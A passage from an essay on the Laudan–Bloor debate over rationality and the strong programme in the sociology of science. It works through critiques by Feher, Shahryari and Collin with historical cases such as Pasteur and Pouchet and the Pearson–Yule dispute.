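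The new definition also adds the main requirement missing from the 1977 rule, that the reasons be the believer's own and have led him to the belief.

The second step is less secure, because Laudan contrasts reasoning with social forces that act on people directly and leaves out social forces that act through their reasons. Perhaps the fellows of the London College of Physicians, who were losing authority to rival practitioners, began to read the mechanical philosophers to share in the prestige of the new science, and then found the arguments convincing. Laudan has to count their belief as rational, since they had prior reasons for it. But if they hadn't been losing authority, they might never have come across those reasons.

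Benda reads Laudan as making rationality independent of social factors by definition, so that no belief could be both rational and socially influenced. Laudan does seem to think of rationality this way, but the definition doesn't imply it. It requires that the physicians had their reasons first, wherever they got them.

Laudan could reply that the physicians' reasons are still a different type of cause from, say, a craze that spreads by imitation. That is true, and it may show that rational and irrational beliefs have different immediate causes. But it doesn't justify the arationality assumption, because a sociologist could still explain why the physicians had the reasons they did.

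Laudan also addressed an argument that reasons are never sufficient by themselves. Any set of observations fits more than one theory, so scientists who settle on one must be relying on something besides the observations. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. On Laudan's reading, Bloor inferred that the additional factor must be social causes. Laudan objected that scientists might instead choose the simpler theory, and would have a good reason to, because simpler theories are easier to test.

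Shahryari denies that Bloor ever drew this conclusion from underdetermination alone. If Bloor did, Laudan's objection is correct, because a reason could determine which theory a scientist chooses just as a social cause could. But this doesn't show that a reason did so in any particular case. To explain why an astronomer picked one of two theories that fitted his observations, a historian still has to find out whether the astronomer cared about simplicity, his teacher's approval, or both.

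### Seven planets and seven virtues

Laudan reprinted the paper in 1996 with an appendix, and Feher, a philosopher at the Technical University of Budapest, published her criticism the same year. Bloor had already accused Laudan of changing the meaning of "rational" during his argument. Feher added that Laudan confused having reasons with having good reasons.

She takes an example from Newton-Smith, in which a man believes there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. Astronomers before Copernicus did count seven planets, because they included the Sun and the Moon. The man has a reason, and we can suppose he had it before he formed the belief. Laudan has to decide whether to call him rational.

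If Laudan says yes, his definition makes almost every belief rational. Feher points out that alchemists could appeal to their ancient texts and that creationists appeal to the Bible. She suspects that nobody accepts a belief without some reason, though she adds that this is a question for cognitive psychologists. If she is right, every belief is rational on Laudan's definition, and sociologists have nothing left to explain.

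If Laudan denies that the man's belief is rational, he must mean that the number of virtues isn't a good reason for believing anything about planets. But that changes his definition, which required only that the believer have reasons. It also ruins his argument. The man reasoned from the virtues to the planets, just as an astronomer might reason from observations of the sky, so the same type of cause, a reason, now explains both an irrational belief and a rational one. Feher calls this a strange mirror image of Bloor's principle, and again it leaves sociologists with nothing to explain.

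It is easy to read "reasons" as "good reasons". Benda's summary of the definition includes the word "good", but the sentence Feher quotes does not. Laudan needs the definition without "good" to claim that only rational beliefs come from reasoning, but that definition would also count as rational some beliefs that most people would not.

Feher suggests that Laudan could have distinguished giving reasons for a belief from justifying it, as Newton-Smith did. A belief would then be rational if the believer correctly inferred it from true premises. This deals with the seven virtues, but it creates a problem that she doesn't discuss. Because of the smudge, Anna misread the last figure in her column as 36. Feher's suggestion would make Anna's answer irrational, even though she correctly added the figures as she saw them. Laudan would do better to require premises that the believer had good grounds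 to accept.

Laudan also has a fairly good answer to the charge that his definition counts almost every belief as rational. He requires the reasons to come before the belief, and people often think of their reasons afterwards. The slave owner in Newton-Smith's other example may have many arguments for his belief that black people are less intelligent. If he first believed it because it suited him and found the arguments later, he is irrational on Laudan's definition, and a sociologist may explain his belief. Many beliefs are probably like this, so Feher's suspicion that everyone reasons first seems wrong.

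But the same requirement also classes some ordinary knowledge as irrational. To add the units in her column, Anna relies on the fact that 7 and 8 make 15. Suppose she learned this through her teacher's drills, not by reasoning. She could prove it now by counting on her fingers, but she would be giving that reason years after she acquired the belief. On Laudan's definition, Anna is irrational to believe that 7 and 8 make 15, while the man with the seven virtues is rational. If Laudan replied that her teacher's word was reason enough, then a child who picks up a prejudice from his father would have a reason too, and the definition would again count almost every belief as rational.

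Laudan has identified a real difference between beliefs that people reason their way to and beliefs that they don't, but it isn't the difference between rational and irrational belief. He could drop the word "rational" and claim only that reasoned and unreasoned beliefs have different immediate causes. That claim follows almost directly from what the words mean, but it wouldn't refute rational symmetry.

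### Kepler, Galileo and the tides

Feher's other criticism starts from Laudan's own view that standards of rationality change over time. Kepler thought that the Moon causes the tides by attracting the sea. Galileo rejected this idea as Hermetic, meaning that it belonged with ancient writings on magic and hidden sympathies in nature, and explained the tides by the Earth's motion instead. Today we accept that the Moon attracts the sea, and we think Galileo had bad reasons for his theory.

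If, by the standards of their time, Galileo's belief was rational and Kepler's wasn't, a follower of Laudan would explain Galileo's belief by reasons and Kepler's by social or psychological causes. If the verdicts are reversed by today's standards, it seems that the explanations must be swapped too. Feher concludes that, given enough time, reasons and social causes will each have explained both beliefs, which is what Bloor's principle requires.

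This criticism is easier to answer. Kepler formed his belief in the early seventeenth century, and nothing discovered later can have affected how he formed it. Laudan can say that a belief is rational if the evidence and standards available to the believer supported it when he formed it. Later discoveries then change our opinion of the theory but not the explanation of why Kepler held it. Laudan had already argued this way about Wegener and continental drift.

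The tides would have served Feher better as another example of her first criticism. Kepler and Galileo both had reasons for their theories, presumably in advance, so both were rational by the 1981 definition, and reasons explain what each believed. But those reasons don't explain why the two men disagreed about what counted as a reason. Kepler was willing to explain the sea's movement by an attraction from the Moon, and Galileo thought this wasn't a proper explanation.

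Laudan left room for sociologists to study disagreements of this kind. In a passage that Feher quotes, he asks which social factors shape how rationality evolves. He imagines a "sociology of the rational" that would explain why certain things counted as good reasons in certain cultures, and recommends it to Bloor in place of the strong programme. Iseda later made a similar proposal, using the example of a country with an unusually low crime rate. Sociologists would normally look for what makes the rate so low rather than argue that the country is nothing special, and Iseda thinks they should study the success of science in the same way.

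This concession is larger than Laudan seems to have realised. Suppose a sociologist discovers that the mathematicians who taught Galileo trained their pupils to distrust hidden attractions. Laudan allows her to use this training to explain why Galileo counted some things as good reasons and not others. But Galileo rejected Kepler's theory because it relied on a hidden attraction. If his training explains his distrust, and his distrust explains why he rejected the theory, then his training helps explain a belief that he reached by reasoning.

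Laudan could insist that where Galileo got his standards and why he rejected Kepler's theory are separate questions, and that a historian may answer only the second. That is fine if she only wants to know why Galileo rejected the theory, but to explain why he and Kepler disagreed about the tides, she has to ask where their standards came from.

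## Bloor's reply of 1981

Bloor's reply, *The Strengths of the Strong Programme*, directly followed Laudan's paper in the same issue of *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*. Bloor wrote that Laudan's criticisms called for "a thorough counter-attack" more than a defence, and went through them one by one. He argued repeatedly that finding a good reason for a belief doesn't rule out a social cause as well.

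Bloor rejected some of Laudan's charges as misreadings. Laudan had accused him of sociologism, the view that sociology alone can fully explain science. According to Benda, Bloor pointed to passages in his own book where he says that a full explanation also needs psychology, biology and other fields. They still disagreed about whether a full explanation could leave out sociology, which Laudan found quite conceivable and Bloor did not.

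Bloor also denied having said that philosophers think rational beliefs have no causes. He had said that they treat the rationality of a belief as enough to explain it. As evidence he quoted Lakatos, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and Laudan's own advice to inquire no further once a thinker has done what is rational. Calling good reasons "causes" does not answer this complaint, because Bloor objects to letting a belief's rationality decide whether the historian may look for further causes. He is right about this. Laudan had shown that rational beliefs have causes, but his 1977 rule still makes further inquiry depend on whether the belief was rational.

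Laudan had said that nobody can call a field scientific without a general account of what science is. Bloor agreed that there is no such account, since science is an institution that changes over time, but he didn't think he needed one. A piano pupil can try to copy her teacher's playing even if she can't say what is special about it. He thought sociologists could copy the habits of laboratory scientists in the same way.

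This explains how people can learn a skill without a definition of it. But a pupil may copy the wrong thing, such as her teacher's humming. Laudan and Bloor disagreed about which of scientists' habits to copy. Laudan thought scientists readily use different models for things that seem to work differently, and Bloor thought they look for causes without first deciding which results they approve of.

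### Practical success

Laudan had argued that scientists hold many beliefs because those beliefs have worked. Bloor agreed that success matters, but said that judging one theory more successful than another is complicated and that scientists often disagree about it.

Suppose two farmers, a landowner with savings and a tenant who would be evicted if he missed the rent, compare early and late sowing over six years. Early sowing gives 30 sacks in five of the years and 6 in the other, when frost kills the seedlings. Late sowing gives 24 sacks every year. Early sowing has the better total, 156 sacks to 144, but late sowing has the better worst year, 24 sacks to 6. The landowner may go by the total and the tenant by the worst year. They agree about the harvests, so to explain why they disagree about which method is more successful, we have to mention that one owns his land and the other rents it.

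Laudan could say that the rent gives the tenant a good reason to sow late. It does, but the tenant has that reason because he is a tenant, so the reason and the social cause belong to the same explanation. Bloor's reply works less well when one method is better in every way. If early sowing had given 30 sacks every year, both farmers would have preferred it, and their social positions would explain very little.

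Bloor cites several studies of Newton's followers and their quarrel with Leibniz. Newton's theory of gravitation had mixed success. It predicted the motions of the planets very accurately, but Leibniz counted it as a failure that the theory gave no mechanism by which one body could attract another across empty space. In one of the studies, Margaret Jacob connected the appeal of Newton's ideas in England with church politics around the revolution of 1688. This may help explain why some Englishmen took up the theory so readily, but it explains less well why French astronomers, who had no stake in the Church of England, accepted it later. The theory's accurate predictions better explain why both groups accepted it.

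### Why evidence doesn't settle the choice

Laudan had said that when the evidence fits more than one theory, scientists can choose the simpler one. To see the problem that this was meant to solve, suppose a physicist measures a quantity *y* at three values of *x*. She gets 1 when *x* is 1, 2 when *x* is 2, and 3 when *x* is 3. The rule *y* = *x* fits her results. So does

*y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3),

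because the added term is zero at all three points. The two rules disagree when *x* is 4, where the simple one gives 4 and the other gives 10. If she takes a fourth measurement and gets 4, she can discard the longer rule. But she could then multiply its added term by (*x* − 4), and the new rule would fit all four results. However many measurements she takes, more than one rule will fit them.

Almost everyone would choose *y* = *x*, so Laudan's appeal to simplicity works well here. Bloor replied that there are many ways to judge a theory's simplicity, and that we still have to explain why scientists preferred one of them. For astronomers in the 1590s, for example, Copernicus's system was simpler if they considered only astronomy, but Tycho's was simpler if they also counted the new physics that a moving Earth would require. If an astronomer says he chose the simpler system, we still don't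 know why he judged simplicity as he did.

Bloor thought that social causes would explain this. According to Shahryari, Bloor argues that an observation is evidence for a theory only given further assumptions, which he traces to scientists' interests. Scientists can also rescue any theory from an awkward result by adding a suitable assumption. Bloor says that only the tradition they work in limits which rescues they take seriously.

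The physicist's measurements show that something besides the evidence influences her choice, but they don't show that this influence is social. It could be something all people share, such as a liking for straight lines. If people everywhere chose *y* = *x*, differences between social groups couldn't explain why. To show a social cause, a historian needs to find groups that had the same evidence but chose differently. Westman's comparison of astronomers at universities and at royal courts is evidence of this kind, though he would also have to show that the two groups knew the same arguments.

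### Two meanings of "rational"

Bloor's most important criticism is of Laudan's argument against rational symmetry, in which Laudan calls a belief rational if the believer had reasons for it beforehand. In a passage that Feher quotes, Bloor says that Laudan's notion of rationality "begins as a descriptive concept, but finishes as an evaluative one", and that it also changes from a property of an individual into a property of a group.

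When we say that Anna reasoned before she wrote 111, we describe something that happened in her head. We could find out whether it happened without judging how well she reasoned. When her examiners call the answer rational, they evaluate it by standards they share with other people who do arithmetic. An answer can be both reasoned and rational, but a belief can also be one without the other.

| | People today approve of the belief | People today reject the belief |
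|---|---|---|
| The believer reasoned first | Anna's total, from the figures she could see | There are seven planets because there are seven virtues |
| The believer didn't reason first | A drilled pupil's belief that 7 and 8 make 15 | A prejudice that a child picks up from his father |

Laudan's definition separates the top row from the bottom row. Rational symmetry is about the columns, because Bloor wants the same types of cause to explain the beliefs people approve of and the beliefs they reject. If all the approved beliefs were in the top row and all the rejected ones in the bottom row, the two divisions would be the same. Because the divisions differ, Laudan can prove that the rows have different causes without proving anything about the columns.

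Bloor took the term "natural rationality" from Barnes for the ability that people use in the top row. It means the ordinary human capacity to draw conclusions, as distinct from the standards by which a group decides which conclusions are good. Bloor cites the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande of central Africa, which has many examples of this capacity. The Azande consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. If two consultations contradicted each other, they might conclude that something was wrong with the poison, just as a chemist whose test gave two different results might suspect an impure chemical. The Azande and the chemist both reason competently, although most of us think that only the chemist's test is informative.

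If natural rationality helps to produce both beliefs, it gives the sociologist no reason to explain them by different types of cause. And because everyone has it, it can't by itself explain why the chemist and the Azande believe different things. We also need something that differs between them, such as what they learned about poison when they were young.

Laudan has a reasonable answer to part of this. Everyone can reason, but people reason about only some of their beliefs. One brother may give up the family's prejudice because he thought about it, while the other keeps it because he didn't. Reasoning then explains the difference between them, even though both are capable of it.

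The charge of equivocation therefore defeats Laudan's stronger conclusion, that rational symmetry is false. It doesn't defeat his weaker conclusion, that reasoned and unreasoned beliefs have different immediate causes. But the weaker conclusion doesn't support his arationality assumption of 1977, because historians who follow that rule sort beliefs by their merits.

Laudan might try to recover some of the stronger conclusion by restating it as a claim about frequency. Suppose that scientists reached 80 of every 100 beliefs we approve of by reasoning, but only 30 of every 100 we reject. Reasoning would then cause approved beliefs much more often than rejected ones. But we would have to investigate both kinds of belief to discover these figures, and a historian who used them to explain every approved belief by reasoning would be wrong about 20 in every 100.

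### Accurate sight and illusion

Bloor defended symmetry by comparing beliefs with perceptions. Psychologists use the same theories to explain why we see some things accurately and others inaccurately. Richard Gregory, a psychologist cited by Bloor, had a well-known explanation of the illusion in which a line ending in outward-spreading fins looks longer than an equal line ending in arrowheads. Gregory thought that the fins look like the far corner of a room, so the brain treats that line as more distant and enlarges it to compensate. The brain makes the same adjustment when we watch a man walk away and correctly see that he isn't shrinking.

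If Gregory was right, the same mechanism produces both the illusion and the accurate perception. A psychologist who studied only illusions, on the grounds that we see the man correctly because he really is that size, would miss this. A psychologist uses the knowledge that the lines are equal to recognise the illusion, but not to decide which type of cause produced it.

The comparison is a strong argument against a rule that forbids studying successes. It is weaker evidence that the same types of cause explain every success and every failure, because some errors of perception come about differently. A man with a high fever who sees spiders on a blank wall isn't making a mistaken adjustment for distance. Psychologists have to find out in each case whether an error has the same mechanism as accurate sight.

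According to Benda, Bloor replied to Laudan that symmetry only requires investigators to be open to every kind of cause, whatever anyone thinks of the belief. Bloor therefore seems to have accepted that rational and irrational beliefs may turn out to have different kinds of cause. Laudan's argument would succeed only if symmetry required identical explanations.

This demand is much weaker than the third tenet. The third tenet rules out the schoolteacher's explaining Ben's 91 by haste and Anna's 111 by insight, but this demand allows it as long as she first asked about haste, schooling and insight for both pupils. Bloor has therefore changed the meaning of "symmetry" while accusing Laudan of changing the meaning of "rational".

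Laudan could accept the weaker demand, which the doctor with the two coughing patients satisfies. But he would then have to give up the arationality assumption, which settles the type of cause in advance. If symmetry demands only this, Bloor has a good case against the rule of 1977, and Laudan has no case against symmetry. Bloor also believed that social causes are always present, but he would have to show that separately.

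### Charleton's change of mind

Laudan had briefly discussed Brown's study of the London College of Physicians in *Progress and Its Problems*. He suggested that Walter Charleton may have accepted the mechanical philosophy because it was "rationally preferable to its alternatives", as Charleton himself explained in "400 turgid pages". Bloor replied in a note that this might be so, but it depended on whose standard of rationality Laudan meant.

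If Laudan meant a standard of Charleton's own time, a historian would have to find out what Charleton thought it was rational to consider. She would also have to explain why his judgements differed from those of the people around him and from his earlier views. Bloor says she would then "have engaged in the very exercise that Laudan is criticizing". If Laudan meant a standard that holds in every period, Bloor asks why he didn't use it to explain Charleton's choice, instead of saying that such an explanation might exist.

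Charleton's earlier views need explaining. In 1650 he published translations of Jan Baptist van Helmont, a chemist who explained disease by active spiritual powers in the body. By 1654 he was defending the view that everything is made of atoms in motion. The merits of that view can't explain his change of mind if he already knew of them in 1650.

The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had published a long defence of atomism in 1649, and Charleton relied on it heavily in his own book. If Charleton read Gassendi after finishing his translations, he had new reasons to change his mind, and these may largely explain why he did.

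Bloor is therefore only partly right that the historian would already be doing sociology. Discovering which arguments convinced one physician, and when he came across them, is a biographer's work. It becomes sociology if the arguments people found convincing varied with the groups they belonged to. For example, physicians who were losing patients to rivals might have found Gassendi convincing while equally well-read physicians with secure incomes did not. Brown's account of the College suggests there could have been such a pattern. We can't check this from Laudan's remark that the arguments might have convinced Charleton.

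Bloor also complained that Laudan discussed Forman, Shapin and Brown separately and answered each differently. He said that this is always possible and avoids the combined weight of a growing body of work. Bloor cited studies of botanical classification, statistics, the wave theory of light and much else.

A dozen sound studies are stronger evidence than one if historians would have published them whatever they found. But a historian who looked for political influences on botany and found none might well have written about something else. So Bloor's list probably makes such influences seem more common than they were, and its strength as evidence depends a good deal on how well each study withstands criticism.

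### Pasteur and Pouchet

One of the studies on Bloor's list received a detailed reply. In *Science, Politics and Spontaneous Generation in Nineteenth Century France*, the historians Farley and Geison (1974) gave a partly political explanation of a dispute between the chemist Louis Pasteur and the naturalist Félix Pouchet. Pouchet believed that living things can arise from lifeless matter. Pasteur thought the growth in Pouchet's flasks came from airborne germs. The question was already old, and *Louis Pasteur* recounts that in 1836 Theodor Schwann had passed air through a flame before letting it into a flask of boiled infusion.

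Pouchet tried to exclude airborne germs by using artificial air. According to *The Life Work of Pasteur*, he put a boiling-hot infusion into the apparatus, and mould appeared within eight days. Pasteur told a Paris audience that the experiment was faultless in every respect that Pouchet had thought of. But Pouchet had not purified the mercury in his trough, which could have carried dust from the air into his apparatus. Pasteur then darkened the room and let in a beam of light.

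The mould was compatible with both theories. Pasteur could attribute it to dirty mercury. When a flask stayed clear, Pouchet could say that boiling had destroyed something that new life needed. Bloor's argument about evidence predicts situations like this, in which each side can keep its theory by adding an assumption.

Farley and Geison argued that politics helped decide which assumption the French Academy of Sciences accepted. Under Napoleon III, many conservatives associated spontaneous generation with atheism because it seemed to let life begin without a creator. Farley and Geison also thought that Pouchet's experiments were as sound as Pasteur's. Pouchet used hay infusions, which can contain bacterial spores that survive boiling at 100 °C, so growth might have appeared however carefully he kept out dust. In 1862 the Academy awarded Pasteur its Alhumbert Prize and elected him a member,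 according to the encyclopedia entry *Pasteur, Louis*.

Roll-Hansen (1979) defended Pasteur's experimental grounds in *Experimental method and spontaneous generation*. He described Pasteur as combining bold ideas with a critical attitude and thorough tests. In a later paper he argued that the dispute was mainly about the results of particular experiments, and that the Academy favoured Pasteur because of how the two men had conducted their experiments.

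There is good evidence for Roll-Hansen's view. Pasteur tested his suspicion about the mercury by doing without it in his best-known experiment. He boiled broth in flasks with long, bent necks that let in air but trapped dust, and the broth stayed clear until he broke off the necks. Pouchet's results were sometimes very odd. In 1859 he reported that mould had grown in a flask whose air had passed through sulphuric acid, but not in a flask left open to ordinary air. This is hard to explain on either man's theory and suggests that Pouchet was careless.

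The political explanation of Pouchet's position is also less secure than it looks. In 1972 Farley described Pouchet as part of a backward-looking generation, but in 1974 Farley and Geison presented him as a liberal. Pouchet also admired the medieval theologian Albert the Great for combining religious orthodoxy with experiment, so he was not an obvious ally of the atheists.

Roll-Hansen's case seems strong enough to explain why a careful chemist would have rejected spontaneous generation even without a political motive. But politics may still have influenced the Academy, whose members could have been impressed by Pasteur's experiments and also glad of the result. A historian could test this by comparing Catholic members with freethinking ones who knew the same experiments. If both groups reached the same verdict, Farley and Geison's explanation would be much weaker. If the freethinkers were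 far more willing to side with Pouchet, Roll-Hansen's explanation would be incomplete.

Under Laudan's rule, a historian who agreed that the Academy's verdict was rational would have no reason to make this comparison, but the strong programme would require it. She would also have to study the experiments as closely as Roll-Hansen did, because a historian who considers every kind of cause has to include the evidence.

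## The second round, 1982 to 1996

In 1982 Laudan answered Bloor with "More on Bloor", a short rejoinder in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, the journal where the argument had begun. The philosopher James Robert Brown reprinted Laudan's original paper with Bloor's reply in a 1984 collection, *Scientific Rationality: The Sociological Turn*. Laudan continued to stand by the paper, and in 1996 he republished it unchanged except for a new appendix.

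According to Shahryari's *The Strong Program and Asymmetrical Explanation of the History of Science* (2022), Laudan wrote in 1981 that rational symmetry would be defensible if Bloor could give a sociological account of reasons. This condition was fair because Laudan's argument relied on a contrast between reasoning and social forces. If reasoning were also a social process, he would no longer have two types of cause to contrast. Bloor tried to meet the condition in two papers, the first written with Barnes.

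### Credibility and local standards

Barnes and Bloor published "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge" in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* summarises its central claim, the equivalence postulate, as the view that all beliefs are on a par as regards the causes of their credibility. A belief is credible here if people find it believable, whether or not it is true. The postulate applies the symmetry principle to credibility, so a historian who asks why people came to believe in astrology should ask the same about astronomy and expect the same kinds of answer.

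Laudan could agree that something always makes a belief credible, and add that in astronomy it was good reasons. Barnes and Bloor therefore needed to say what a good reason is. In a sentence Freedman quotes, they deny that any standards are "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". In their view, the standards for good reasons come only from human society. They don't deny that people have evidencing reasons, the considerations a person takes as evidence for a belief, or that these reasons cause beliefs.

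Freedman compares these standards to table manners. Someone who chews with her mouth open breaks a real rule of our society, even if other societies don't have it. Similarly, someone who knowingly holds two inconsistent beliefs breaks one of our rules of reasoning. Barnes and Bloor can therefore still call a belief irrational, as long as they mean irrational by the standards of some group.

Laudan could reply that some standards work better than others, regardless of who accepts them. Suppose one group of doctors tests drugs on patients who know whether they are getting the drug, and another group tests them on patients who don't know. If the first group's drugs keep failing in ordinary use and the second group's don't, the second group has a better way of finding drugs that work. Barnes and Bloor can answer that this comparison relies on standards too, since we have to count recoveries and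 assume that both groups want them. But both groups probably want recoveries and agree on how to count them. If so, the first group is using a worse method by its own standards, and saying only that each method is locally accepted is misleading. Barnes and Bloor's relativism is much harder to refute when two groups have different aims or disagree about what counts as success.

The equivalence postulate doesn't depend on this relativism. A historian can be sure that secrecy improves drug trials and still ask what made the idea credible to the first doctors who adopted it. Freedman later argued that the symmetry principle doesn't follow from the relativism.

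### Reasons as social factors

Bloor went further in his new paper for Brown's collection, "The Sociology of Reasons: Why Epistemic Factors are Really Social Factors". He was replying to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who had distinguished epistemic factors in science, such as evidence and argument, from social ones. In passages that Shahryari quotes, Bloor calls this a false dichotomy. He says that we can't understand reasons and inferences apart from people's training, conventions and historical circumstances, and that nothing else "lies behind our reasoning" for its steps to match.

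Bloor supported this view with an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks him to continue it. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to add two each time, but the pupil learned what "add two" means from a limited number of examples, and he thinks 1004 fits them. Bloor concludes that only the agreement of other people who use the rule makes 1002 the correct answer. He and his colleagues called this view finitism and applied it to all concepts.

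The word "planet" is a good example. By 2005 astronomers were using it for nine bodies that orbit the Sun. They then announced the discovery of Eris, which is about the size of Pluto, and their earlier uses of the word didn't settle whether Eris was a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

If Bloor is right about reasons, Laudan's boundary between rational and social explanation disappears. Suppose an astronomer believed in 2007 that the Sun has eight planets, on the grounds that Pluto shares its region of space with many other bodies. This was a good reason by then, so under the arationality assumption a sociologist may not explain her belief. But it was a good reason largely because astronomers had voted in 2006 on a definition of "planet". If every reason depends on social agreement in this way, a historian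 who explains a belief by its rational merits is already giving a social explanation. Laudan's rule would then allow sociologists to explain a belief only when one kind of social cause had failed to explain it. That might divide up work within sociology, but it wouldn't limit sociology as a whole.

The number of planets is a favourable case for Bloor, because it depends heavily on how astronomers choose to classify things. The astronomer also believes that Pluto takes about 248 years to go round the Sun. She relies on conventions here too, such as what a year is and which instruments to trust. But no vote could have given her good evidence that Pluto takes 100 years. To explain why she believes the figure is 248 and not 100, we have to mention where astronomers saw Pluto. Bloor always allowed that experience helps to cause scientific beliefs. If experience also helps to make something a good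 reason, then reasons aren't entirely social, and his subtitle is too strong.

Collin (2022), in *Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program*, makes a different objection, that Bloor doesn't distinguish between society determining which answer is correct and society causing people to give the answers they do. Wittgenstein's argument is mainly about correctness. It may show that agreement makes 1002 correct, but it doesn't explain why this pupil wrote 1004, let alone show that class interests influenced him. Collin concludes that the argument can't support the case studies by Forman, Shapin and others, which were about such causes.

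He is right about the case studies. But Bloor doesn't need class interests to remove Laudan's boundary, because training and conventions are also social causes, and a pupil's training helps explain why he writes 1002. Relying on these causes makes Bloor's conclusion less exciting, since many philosophers who would deny that politics influenced Pasteur's judges would agree that Pasteur had to learn chemistry from other people.

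### Pearson, Yule and the contingency table

Bloor's more interesting evidence came from cases where experts applied different standards to the same figures. He mentions one in his 1984 conference paper, which Hronszky and colleagues published. In the early twentieth century, the British statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure the association between two attributes that a person either has or lacks. Suppose a doctor records these results for 200 smallpox patients.

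| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 90 | 10 |
| Not vaccinated | 60 | 40 |

Yule's coefficient compares the products of the two diagonals:

*Q* = (90 × 40 − 10 × 60) / (90 × 40 + 10 × 60) = 3000 / 4200 ≈ 0.71.

Pearson assumed that a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution lay behind each attribute, and estimated the correlation between the two quantities. For this table his method gives about 0.57. Yule thought this assumption absurd in such cases, since everyone who has died is equally dead. As Bloor says, Pearson insisted on a measure analogous to the one for quantities such as height. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie connected this with Pearson's support for eugenics. Pearson wanted to show how strongly people inherit characteristics that he couldn't measure on a scale, and to compare the results with those for height.

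Bloor thinks disputes like this are awkward for people who explain rational beliefs by their merits. If a philosopher decides both men were rational, rationality can't explain why they disagreed. If he decides neither was, he leaves the whole dispute to the sociologist. He can use his own type of explanation for just one side, and only if he thinks the other side was irrational. Laudan could accept this, since he had always let sociologists explain choices between equally good theories. But accepting it makes his exemption of rational beliefs from sociological explanation less important, because in many serious scientific disputes both sides probably have respectable reasons.

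The table also shows how far a reason can be social. MacKenzie may well have explained why Pearson wanted coefficients that he could compare, but that doesn't explain why Pearson's method gives 0.57 for this table rather than 0.2. Bloor would say that agreement among mathematicians determines what counts as applying the method correctly. Even so, if 30 vaccinated patients had died instead of 10, the doctor would have got a different figure without any change in that agreement.

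### Orthodox and heretical chemists

In the same paper Bloor compares Laudan with some nineteenth-century historians of the Church. Ferdinand Christian Baur, a theologian at Tübingen, had explained early Christian doctrine by the competing interests of two parties, the followers of Paul and the followers of Peter. His opponents, the supernaturalists, gave this sort of explanation only for heresy, which they attributed to ambition, ignorance or sin. They attributed correct beliefs to divine inspiration. Laudan had advised inquiring no further when a thinker does what is rational. Bloor replaces "rational" with "orthodox" and gets a principle that the supernaturalists would have accepted.

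This is a little unfair to Laudan. A historian can find out from Kepler's letters whether he knew a certain argument, but she can't find out from a bishop's letters whether the Holy Spirit inspired him. The comparison works better as a warning about interests. Bloor points out that interests usually come in opposing pairs. If chemists gave up phlogiston, Joseph Priestley's reputation would suffer and Lavoisier's would improve. A historian who looks for interests only on the losing side will wrongly conclude that only Priestley had any.

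But the interests she has found don't explain much about the outcome. Each man's interest in his own theory may help to explain why neither gave way, but it can't explain why almost all the other chemists came to agree with Lavoisier. For that she needs to know what interests those chemists had, if any, and what they thought of the experiments.

### Shahryari's objection

In 2021 Shahryari argued that Bloor's account of reasons undermines his original complaint against Laudan. The argument can be set out in four steps.

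1. An explanation is asymmetrical if it uses different types of cause for rational and irrational beliefs.
2. Explaining rational beliefs by reasons and irrational ones by social causes is asymmetrical.
3. So reasons and social causes are different types of cause.
4. But reasons are social causes, and so they are the same type of cause.

Bloor needs the first two steps for his complaint, and the third follows from them. The fourth, which is the conclusion of "The Sociology of Reasons", contradicts the third. If Bloor keeps the fourth, he has to give up the second. But then the schoolteacher who explains Anna's 111 by her insight into arithmetic and Ben's 91 by his haste is using the same type of cause for both, and Bloor has no reason to object.

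Shahryari's own example comes from Bloor's 2011 book about British and German theories of how a wing produces lift. A follower of Lakatos could write that the Germans accepted the better theory because they had good reasons, while economic pressure or bad philosophy misled the British. If reasons are social causes, that account is as symmetrical as Bloor's own.

In *Returning to Bloor and the Strong Program*, Collin (2022) denies that there is a contradiction. He argues that a biologist can say that a film crew has gone to look for Bigfoot without admitting that Bigfoot exists. In the same way, Bloor can say that philosophers explain some beliefs by reasons and others by social causes without admitting that these are really two types of cause, because he is only describing what the philosophers think they are doing.

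This would free Bloor from the formal contradiction, since he could reject the second step as stated and say only that his opponents believe it. It doesn't fully answer Shahryari, who replied that Bloor accused these historians of prejudice, and not just of a mistaken theory about causes. Collin agrees that Bloor objected to their practice as well. But this leaves unexplained what is wrong with the practice if all the causes the historians cite are of one type.

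I think Bloor's 1981 reply contains the answer. Suppose an insurance inspector blames careless tenants for every fire in a poor street and faulty wiring for every fire in a rich one. Both start fires by heating something until it burns, so in a broad sense he always gives the same type of cause. We would still object, because he decides on the cause from the address, before he looks at the building. Bloor can make the same complaint about a historian who decides on the cause of a belief by asking whether it was rational. This complaint doesn't depend on whether reasons are social, so Shahryari's argument doesn't affect it. Shahryari's argument does defeat the complaint as Bloor stated it in his third tenet, which is about types of cause.

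Shahryari considers several repairs of his own. The simplest is that Bloor changed his mind and stopped regarding reasons and social causes as different types. Shahryari finds some evidence of this in Bloor's later work, but thinks that Bloor could then not explain what he means when he still calls his opponents' explanations asymmetrical. The repair would also make his opponents' histories acceptable.

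A better repair is to treat reasons and social causes as two levels of explanation. Anna wrote 111 because she carried the 2, and she carried the 2 because her school had trained her to. An explanation is then asymmetrical if it stops at reasons for Anna but goes on to social causes for Ben. This fits the dispute well, because Laudan's advice was about when to stop inquiring, and Bloor always objected to stopping early for rational beliefs. It also lets sociologists add to an explanation by reasons without denying it.

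Shahryari's other repair is to treat social factors as only part of a reason. Reasons and purely social causes would then be different types, so the second step would be true again and the fourth false. But a sociologist would still have something to explain about every rational belief. Shahryari thinks Bloor's arguments support this weaker claim just as well as the stronger one. The smallpox table and Pluto's orbit suggest that only the weaker claim is true.

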